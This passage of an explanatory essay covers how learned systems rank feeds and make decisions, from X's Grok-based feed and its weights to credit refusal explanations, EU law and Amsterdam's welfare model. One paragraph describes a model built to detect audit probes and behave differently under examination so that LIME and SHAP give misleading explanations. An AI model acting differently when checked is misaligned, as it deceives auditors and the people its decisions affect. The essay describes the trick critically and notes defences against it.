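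A written answer is harder to fix in that way. The debugging screen can show why a page ranked high enough for the model to use, but not why the model wrote a particular sentence. Even the choice of pages may be harder to trace. According to the notes of Nayak's call, Google's Gemini app can base its answers on pages from FastSearch, which the notes cite as proof of RankEmbed's quality. According to the same notes, RankEmbed can do badly on rare queries, although Nayak testified in 2023 that it was especially helpful on them. It may help when it adds a few pages to a long list that other signals then sort, but do worse when it chooses pages mostly by itself.

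Judging by the public evidence, Google's engineers probably still have a good deal of control over the order of the links, because the last detailed accounts describe a formula with learned signals inside it. For the written answers, they have to rely much more on testing what the model writes.

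## Who decides what a social media feed shows when a neural network ranks it?

Google kept its learned scores inside a formula that its engineers could read and adjust. X, the social network known as Twitter until July 2023, has given a neural network a larger role in ranking. For each post that might go into a user's default "For You" feed, the network estimates how likely that user is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. A short formula then combines these estimates into a score, and staff at X choose how much each action counts.

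X is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), so it is the obvious case to study.

### The system Twitter published in 2023

Twitter first released its ranking code in spring 2023. Engineers had written many of the inputs and rules by hand, including a boost for recent posts. A neural network called the Heavy Ranker predicted what the user would do with each tweet. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) lists ten predicted actions, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

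Twitter also published its scoring weights, which set how much each predicted action counts. These are separate from the weights inside the network. According to CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, a like at first counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the tweet's author answered 75 times as much. Twitter soon revised the figures. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page about the same system, lists a weight of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like.

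A commentary from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University approved of two features of the formula. It gave "Not interested" clicks a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by spending some time rejecting tweets. It also seemed to ignore whether people paused on a tweet while scrolling. Counting pauses would favour posts that people can't help staring at but would never share.

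However, CSMaP found that the release lacked key parameters, the sets of inputs, and the network's weights. An outsider could see that a predicted reply counted for far more than a predicted like, but couldn't calculate either prediction for any tweet.

### What the Grok-based network does

PPC Land reports that on 10 January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to publish a new ranking system within seven days and to update the code every month. The new system uses a transformer that X adapted from Grok-1, an openly released language model from Musk's company xAI. X (2026) describes how the system works in the notes to a larger release dated 15 May.

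X gathers candidate posts in two ways. One program keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. X finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by comparing a list of numbers for the user with a list for every post, much as Google's RankEmbed matches queries with web pages.

The transformer then receives the candidate posts and a history of what the user has liked, replied to and shared. For each post, it outputs the probability that the user will take each of a set of actions. The May notes list 15 actions, from liking a post to muting its author.

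X prevents the transformer from comparing candidate posts, so its predictions for a post depend only on the user and that post. This makes scores easier to trace and lets X store them for reuse. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, found that X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes. A user who refreshes the feed within that time may get posts from the same pool.

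### How a scoring weight can reverse two posts

X combines the predictions like this:

score = sum of (scoring weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The August release included the scoring weights. Social Media Today lists the main ones, as a Business Insider reporter found them in the code.

| Predicted action | Scoring weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
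| Replying, quoting or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Clicking "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Suppose the network has made these predictions for two posts, and every other probability is zero.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if replies count 5 | Score if replies count 2 |
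|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, a holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 |
| Post B, a political jibe | 4% | 3% | 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 | 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08 |

X's weight of 5 puts the jibe first, but an engineer can put the photo first by lowering the weight to anything below 4. As with Google's learned signal, the engineer can do this without understanding the network. The change applies to every post on X, though, so it also ranks friendly conversations lower.

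*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula multiplies the report weight, −234, by the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not by the number of reports. Some people misread the weights and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because −234 is 468 times the size of 0.5. If the probability of a report is one in 10,000 for the jibe, the jibe loses 0.0234 points and drops to 0.1466, just behind the photo. Reports are so rare that a small weight would have almost no effect.

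For the same reason, an action with a higher weight doesn't necessarily add more to the average score. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that one group with an unaltered feed liked about 5% of posts and reposted about 0.7%. If the network predicted those rates, an average post would get 0.025 points from likes and only 0.007 from reposts, although a repost has twice the weight. Social Media Today concluded from the weights that X's system focuses mainly on driving shares, which may be true but can't be established from the weights alone.

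### Has X removed everything hand-made?

X says in its May notes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." A hand-engineered feature is an input variable that an engineer designed, such as a score for how popular an author is. Later in the notes, X narrows the claim to judging which content is relevant to a user, which the transformer learns from the user's history. This narrower claim is plausible, although people still made some choices there, such as giving the model a post's age in 60-minute steps.

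The claim is wrong as a description of the whole feed. The same notes list ten filters that remove posts before scoring and two that run afterwards. They also describe rules that lower the scores of repeated posts by one author and adjust the scores of posts from strangers. Other parts of the system look up engagement counts, language, brand safety and how many followers two accounts share.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* found the numbers behind many of these rules in the August code:

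- X multiplies the score of a post from a stranger by 0.75. It does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.
- An author's first post in the feed keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. The part above 25% halves each time, so no post drops below a quarter of its score.
- If two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post goes up from 5 to 20.
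- One post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can get a lift to around the 15th place, if fewer than 1,000 people have seen it.

Any of these rules can determine what a user sees. If the jibe in the example comes from a stranger, its score drops from 0.17 to 0.1275 and the photo ranks above it. If the photo comes from someone who follows the user back, its score doubles to 0.30.

X uses a separate set of rules to decide whether it may show a post at all. It applies 26 fewer checks when the user follows the author, so it can hide a post from strangers and still show it to followers. One filter exists only for Brazil's 2026 elections, and a comment in the code quotes the law behind it.

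So X's staff still have many rules they can read and change. These rules can interact in ways that a list of scoring weights doesn't show. X calculates each post's predictions separately, but the post's final position depends on who else has posted and how similar the other posts are.

### What X has published and what outsiders can trace

X's releases have differed in what they include, and code is only one part of it.

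| Release | Code | Scoring weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Much of the ranking code | Yes | No |
| January 2026 | Core of the new system | No | No |
| May 2026 | Adds advertising, content checks and a program that runs the main steps | Only which are positive or negative | A small version |
| August 2026 | 10 to 15 times larger, with more filters and settings | Yes | A ranker that outsiders can run |

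The May release was the first version of the new system that outsiders could run without training a model themselves. According to its description, *the algorithm*, the 2023 code had no file for building the whole system. The small network from May has two layers, each with four attention heads, and represents each item as a list of 256 numbers. Two transformer layers of that width usually have about 1.6 million weights, which would take up only a few megabytes, but the download is about 3 gigabytes. Most of the download is probably tables that convert users, posts and authors into numbers.

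Researchers can record every activation in this small network and test its parts with interventions, but they can't assume the larger network behind the live feed has the same parts. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes X's head of product, Keith Coleman, as saying people could run the ranker outside the company. The accompanying list of new material includes the model's configuration, the filters and the scoring weights, but not the trained weights of the live network.

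An outsider who is given a post's predicted probabilities can now calculate its score and follow most of what happens next. But to find out why the network predicted a 3% chance of a reply, they would need the live network and the user's history. On X's new "Under the Hood" page, people who have posted at least ten times in a month can download a file that shows whether X has put any labels on their account or posts. Its statistics are totals, so users can't tell from them why a particular post reached few people.

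Several Slashdot readers also objected that nobody outside X can check whether the live feed uses the published code. The two could differ even if X has no secret program. In the older system, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, staff could change the scoring weights without changing the code, and the repository contained placeholder values. The August weights are good evidence of how X designed its formula, but weaker evidence of what it is using in December.

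### What engagement ranking does to users

Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's feed in February 2023, shortly before the first code release. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets from the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, in random order. The researchers measured differences between the two sets in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely answers vary.

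| Ranked feed compared with newest-first | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to political opponents in tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Whether readers wanted to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 SD |
| Whether readers wanted to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

Users liked the ranked feed's tweets slightly better overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the newest-first feed. Twitter had found in earlier experiments that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. People may therefore engage with political posts they would rather not see. The study measured immediate reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether anyone's opinions changed in the long term.

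Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied effects over a longer period in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in Nature. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the study tested both switching the ranking on and switching it off. The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the same feed.

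| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the changes in the first column were statistically significant. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of significant changes in the second, because 3,759 people started on the ranked feed and only 1,206 on the chronological one. Switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined measure of political attitudes, but it had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how much they disliked the other side.

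Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because people follow accounts they discover through the ranked feed. Those who had switched it on would have seen about 60% more posts from conservative accounts even in their chronological feeds. These follows could also explain why a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching the ranking off. But the two groups in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had chosen different feeds beforehand, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

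Piccardi and colleagues changed the feed more selectively. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to opponents and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After a three-day baseline, the extension pushed flagged posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers say each change is about as large as three years of the recent trend in hostility between American parties.

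The effects are small and rather uncertain. For the group that saw fewer flagged posts, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Gauthier's study found no such effect, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because Piccardi's extension cut exposure to flagged posts by 91%, while switching between feeds changes many kinds of content at once.

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the feed with what 715 X users said they valued in a survey covering 19 basic values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to get into the ranked feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people often responding to posts because they disagree with them.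 404 Media (2026) adds that Democrats saw more posts that conflicted with their values, and that the study couldn't determine why.

### Is the objective or the opaque network to blame?

None of these experiments compares an opaque network with a readable model that has the same objective, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from opacity. They do show that a readable formula doesn't prevent the effect. Anyone could read Twitter's scoring weights in 2023, soon after Milli and colleagues had measured the extra anger.

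Milli and colleagues came closest to testing the objective by itself. They built a third feed from the same 20 or so tweets per person, keeping the ten that the user most wanted to see, with "yes" scored as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. This rule is simple enough to follow without a neural network, and the feed it produced was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it reduced partisanship mostly by removing tweets from the user's political opponents, and users saw about as much hostility towards those opponents as in Twitter's feed. With only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, the rule may not have had many civil tweets from the other side to use.

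Opacity seems to matter more when people try to predict or fix such effects. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed increased the chance of seeing a conservative post by about 20% and a liberal one by about 3%. It also cut posts from news organisations by 58%. No published scoring weight refers to politics or news, so nobody could have worked out these figures from the formula, and the researchers had to collect and compare the feeds.

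Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute, argues that Musk wouldn't need to order a right-wing slant, because the network can learn that angry posts get attention and populists are good at producing them. The experiments don't test this directly. But Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, so at least some of the slant predates Musk's ownership.

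The network's opacity would also hinder an engineer who wanted less outrage. A 3% chance of a reply may mean that the user is interested or furious, and the formula treats both the same. Google's engineers distrusted clicks for a similar reason. X could train the network to predict hostile replies separately and give them a negative weight without understanding the network's neurons. Piccardi and colleagues changed what people saw without access to the network, by putting a second model after it.

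### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which became law in 2022, regulates feeds without requiring platforms to publish their code. Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must name the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees and explain their relative importance. They must also describe any options for changing the ranking and, if there are several, let users switch between them easily.

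Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The simplest way to comply is to offer a chronological feed of followed accounts. These platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services, including risks from how they recommend content.

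The rule on main parameters works better for a hand-written formula than for X's current system. X could truthfully say that the main criterion is the user's past behaviour, and the user would learn very little. The August code is much more specific and even includes a reason for some of the scoring weights, which is that rare actions need larger ones. But few people will look there, and the law requires an explanation that ordinary users can understand.

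The right to a feed without profiling gives users real control, but the Nature experiment suggests that this control is limited, since switching the ranking off didn't measurably change people's political attitudes. The participants were Americans in 2023, so the results may differ in Europe. Still, switching the ranking off after years of use probably won't undo the effects it has already had.

### What enforcement has produced by late 2026

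The European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 over advertising transparency, researchers' access to data and the platform's design, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. This fine, the EU's best-known penalty against X, had little to do with ranking. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed corrections for those breaches in July 2026.

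In January 2026, the Commission extended an investigation it had opened in 2023 to cover the risks of X's recommender systems, including the move to the Grok-based model. At the same time, it opened a new case about sexualised images that people had made with the Grok chatbot. On 3 December, Vergnolle (2026) still treated the Grok investigation as a test of the law in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, and asked whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has.

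The Commission has also challenged other companies' feeds. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had found Instagram and Facebook in violation of the DSA over addictive design, including personalised recommendations and endless scrolling. On 6 November the Commission told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Evidence for such effects varies between platforms. Milli and colleagues cite research on YouTube which found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than through YouTube's recommendations.

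Regulators can bring cases like these without explaining a network's neurons, but they need evidence of what a feed does to people. The part of X's fine that concerned researchers' access to data may therefore matter for ranking too. Milli, Piccardi and Gauthier and their colleagues all had to collect feeds through desktop browser extensions, which can't record what people see in the phone app.

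## Can a person refused by a learned system be told the real reason?

Someone whose loan application a model has turned down usually wants to know why, and what to change before applying again. American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now sets the rules for these "adverse action notices". Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either give the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

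A lender can easily find the reasons for a refusal in an old-fashioned scorecard, because each answer on the form earns a set number of points. A neural network produces only a total score, so lenders use methods that divide that score among the input variables. These methods need only the applications and their scores, whereas an attribution graph follows the steps inside the network. Employers can use the same methods on a model that ranks job applicants.

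### Comparing the applicant with someone else

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at the bank Wells Fargo. The lender picks a reference applicant whom the model would approve, and divides the difference between that applicant's score and the refused applicant's among the input variables.

Suppose a lender uses this formula, with income in tens of thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 16:

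score = 2 × income + 3 × years at address

An applicant with an income of 4 and two years at the same address scores 14, and the lender refuses. The table compares this applicant with two averages that the lender might have calculated from different groups of customers.

| Average applicant | Average applicant's score | Contribution of income | Contribution of years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
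| Income 6, 3 years | 21 | 2 × (4 − 6) = −4 | 3 × (2 − 3) = −3 |
| Income 5, 4 years | 22 | 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 | 3 × (2 − 4) = −6 |

Each pair of contributions adds up exactly to the gap between the scores. But the main reason for the refusal is income in the first row and time at the address in the second, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

American rules allow this. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender may compare a refused applicant with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Suppose all applicants average an income of 6 and three years at their address, as in the first row, while those who barely passed average 3.5 and three years, for a score of 16. Compared with the second group, the refused applicant scores one point higher on income and three points lower on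 time at the address. One lender could therefore name income as the reason and another could name time at the address, and both would be following the official guidance.

### Shapley values and LIME

The formula above is easy to divide because each variable adds its own points, whatever the value of the other. Nair and colleagues note that the division is no longer obvious when variables interact. Their solution is the Shapley value, from a 1953 paper on sharing a team's winnings among its players.

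The lender starts with the reference applicant's values and changes them to the refused applicant's, one variable at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. A variable's effect may depend on which others have already changed, so its Shapley value is the average over every possible order. For variable k out of K variables:

φₖ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ f(S and k) − f(S) ]

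S is any set of variables other than k, and |S| is the number of variables in it. f(S) is the score of an application with the refused applicant's values for the variables in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S change before k.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example of how averaging each factor's effect can work against an applicant. A higher score means a higher risk. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together. Whichever of these two is counted first adds nothing, and the other then adds 4. Each therefore gets an average of 2, less than missed payments or inquiries, even though the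 pair adds the most to the score.

A notice limited to two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries, but correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of those. If that figure is wrong in the applicant's file, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Splitting the 4 points is sound arithmetic because it avoids counting them twice. Testing each variable separately wouldn't always work better. Shanklin and colleagues point out that when a penalty applies if *either* of two things is wrong, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so separate tests would attribute none of the penalty to either one.

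The number of mixed applications doubles with each extra variable, so thirty separate variables would need more than a billion runs of the model for each reference applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) puts related variables into six groups, which reduces this to 64 runs but loses detail. If a group about credit cards makes a large contribution, the applicant can't tell from this whether the trouble is a high balance or a low limit. SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, typically averages over many reference applicants and often relies on approximations.

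LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), from 2016, needs no reference applicant. The lender generates many altered versions of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily. For the lender with two variables, LIME would recover a weight of 2 for income and 3 for time at the address, so time would look more important. If time were measured in months instead of years, its weight would be 0.25, and income would look more important. The lender therefore has to put the variables on a common scale, and the choice of scale also affects the reason. Nair and colleagues also reject LIME for refusals where the reference applicant is far away and the model's behaviour in between isn't close to linear.

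### How far can anyone rely on these explanations?

People who build models often find that explanation methods give different answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed had run into such disagreements in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online study, practitioners either settled the disagreement with an arbitrary rule, such as always using a favourite method, or did not know how to settle it.

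Some of these disagreements are harmless. LIME describes small changes around one applicant, while a Shapley value describes the distance to another applicant, so the two need not match. But the tests of which explanation is more accurate also disagree. One test keeps only the variables that an explanation names and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Another removes those variables and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose an applicant receives the penalty that applies if either of two things is wrong, and both are wrong. An explanation that names only one of them passes the first test, because that one is enough to trigger the penalty, but fails the second, because the other still triggers it. Shanklin and colleagues show that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

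A dishonest lender could go further and build a model that makes explanation methods give misleading results. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with biased classifiers. Both methods run the model on artificial applications, which often look odd because they combine details such as one person's age and another's work history. A model can learn to recognise them. For example, a lender's model could refuse everyone from one district when the application looks genuine, but score by income when it looks artificial. LIME would then report that income determined the decision. Researchers were still working on defences in 2025 (*SHLIME*). The trick takes deliberate effort, and it is much harder to hide from an auditor who can read the code or compare decisions on real applications.

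Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found a problem that affects honest lenders too. Suppose two models give these points for income, and both use an income of 6 as the reference:

| Income | Points in the first model | Points in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the applicant) | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 (the reference) | 12 | 12 |

In both models, income contributes 8 − 12 = −4. A small rise in income would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second, but the applicant can't tell from the −4 which model the lender uses.

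Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this is a general weakness of methods with two properties. The contributions add up to the difference from the reference ("completeness"), and when variables don't interact, each gets the contribution it would have by itself ("linearity"). SHAP has both. For reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, someone who knows only the contributions can't in general do better than guessing whether raising a variable would raise the score. Nor does a contribution of zero show that small changes to the variable would leave the score unchanged. For example, medical researchers had inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain entry rules for clinical trials made no difference to the measured benefit.

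The theorem concerns what a flexible model could do, so a lender can avoid part of the problem by restricting the model. Nair and colleagues used a network in which a variable such as income can push the score in only one direction, which rules out the second model in the table. Google designs its ranking signals in a similar way. The restriction fixes the direction of income's effect but not its size, because the score might stay flat until income reached 5.9. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, which suggests the problem isn't limited to contrived functions.

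Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and run the model repeatedly to find out. For the lender with two variables, a run with an income of 5 gives 16, enough to pass. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that contributions of single variables fail even for very simple functions if some variables are correlated, but finds that contributions for groups of variables can work. Lenders who group variables to save computing may therefore also get more reliable explanations.

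### What a fixed comparison can offer

A Shapley value is still a true statement about the lender's formula. Anyone with the formula and the average can check a statement such as "Compared with the average applicant who barely passed, your time at this address lowered your score by three points." It becomes misleading when the lender leaves out the comparison, or when the applicant takes it as a prediction of what will happen next time. If the lender also fixes the comparison before any applications arrive, it can't pick the one that produces the most convenient reason.

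*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that the Shapley rule doesn't determine which comparison to use. According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly use a reference near the best possible values. Their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every variable. Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval line, because a refused applicant fell short of that line, not of an ideal customer. That seems right for anyone who plans to reapply. But the line can move when a lender recalibrates its model, so the lender should record the comparison it used for each refusal.

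American lenders rarely need to mention any of this in their notices. The official interpretation allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or whose it was compared with. The applicant in the example could receive only those three words and never learn that one more year, or another $10,000 of income, would have been enough.

### What American lenders still have to disclose

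Lenders must still give accurate reasons for a refusal, despite several changes at the CFPB. They must describe factors they actually scored and can't omit any that was a principal reason. They have to disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear. In its interpretation, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

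In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders must give accurate reasons however complex their algorithms are. The CFPB (2023) added that lenders couldn't copy reasons from its sample checklist if those reasons were inaccurate or too vague. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, including a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring and promotion.

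Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the withdrawals left the law and the official interpretation intact. A lender therefore still can't excuse a vague or false reason by saying that its model is complex. But applicants have lost the regulator's explicit statement of this rule, which might have made complaints easier to win.

Perhaps more importantly, the CFPB also decided to stop using statistical analysis of unequal outcomes, known as disparate impact, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported in April. The rule took effect in July. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and lenders still have to send notices, but each notice covers one refusal. If a model refused women more often because it penalised gaps in employment, the lender could accurately name the gap in every notice,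 and nobody would see the pattern without comparing thousands of decisions.

The credit rules don't cover people refused a job. European law on automated decisions does, at least in principle.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

An Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, tried to get a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. The information it supplied suggested that her credit was good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

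The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a genuine right to an explanation. However complex the calculation, the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible.

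So a complete recording of a neural network's activations would fail as an explanation in law, for much the same reason that Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it usually fails as one in science. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the lending example, the lender would tell the applicant that one more year or another $10,000 would have led to approval. The lender needs no reference applicant for this and can check it by running the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

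Telling an applicant what change would have reversed a refusal still leaves the lender some choice, since many different changes could have done so. A lender could truthfully tell someone to wait ten years when paying off a credit card would also have worked. Nair and colleagues recognise that applicants can change some variables more easily than others, and suggest that a lender could look for the smallest change in those variables that would lead to approval.

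Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, a company that objects must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides. Austrian law generally excluded access when a trade secret was at stake, which the ruling doesn't allow. Review by a court or regulator could also help expose false explanations. An expert in CK's case wanted to check the company's account against scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, and a court can examine such material without passing it all on to her.

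The right applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Companies can't easily avoid the right by buying credit scores from another firm. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the same court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

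### Would a model that people can read be better?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders and courts could avoid the problem of explaining black boxes. In a well-known 2019 article, she argued that organisations should instead use models that people can read for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that agreed with the black box in every case would amount to the same model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also disputes the common claim that black boxes are more accurate. She finds that a readable model often does just as well when the data are tables of meaningful variables, such as income and missed payments.

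The best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared it with much simpler formulas, using data on defendants from one Florida county.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Linear formula with age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |
| More flexible model with seven variables | 65.2% |

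Rudin's group matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences. In a 2018 contest on credit data, her team built a readable model that was about as accurate as the black boxes they tried.

These results are good evidence against assuming that a black box must be more accurate, but weaker evidence that one never is. Reoffending is hard for anyone to predict, which may be why all three models are near 65%. In lending, even a small difference in accuracy affects many people, because one percentage point in a million applications is 10,000 decisions. The argument also doesn't apply to images or ordinary text, where readable models are far behind. OpenAI's weight-sparse language models, for example, need far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability.

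Readable models have clear advantages for credit decisions. A lender can't easily hide a rule about one district in a formula that outsiders can inspect, and anyone who saw the second model's points for income would notice the dip at 5. But being able to read a formula doesn't determine which reason for a refusal is the main one. The lender's two-variable formula is very easy to read, and its main reason still changed with the comparison. The lender could show the applicant that whole formula instead of choosing a main reason, but this becomes less practical with 15 variables, each with its own curve.

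### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam began designing a model of roughly that kind in 2019. Smart Check was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved further investigation, which caseworkers had been doing. The city wanted fewer investigations and less bias. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which gives each input variable a curve that people can plot and read, and adds up the results (some versions also include pairs of variables). Its 15 variables included assets and previous benefits but not gender, nationality or age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an audit of the model. The city supplied the model and code, and itself ran tests on data it couldn't legally share.

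The first version was clearly biased. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. But the figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show that the size of a bias, and even its direction, can depend on how one measures it.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
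| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first two measures but Dutch applicants worse by the third, since flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that every group should bear an equal share of needless investigations.

To correct the bias, the city gave less weight in training to past cases in which applicants with a non-Western nationality had made significant errors, and more weight to similar cases involving applicants with a Western nationality. On the test data, the gap almost disappeared. The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023.

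In this pilot the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds that the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed a closer look. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on consultants.

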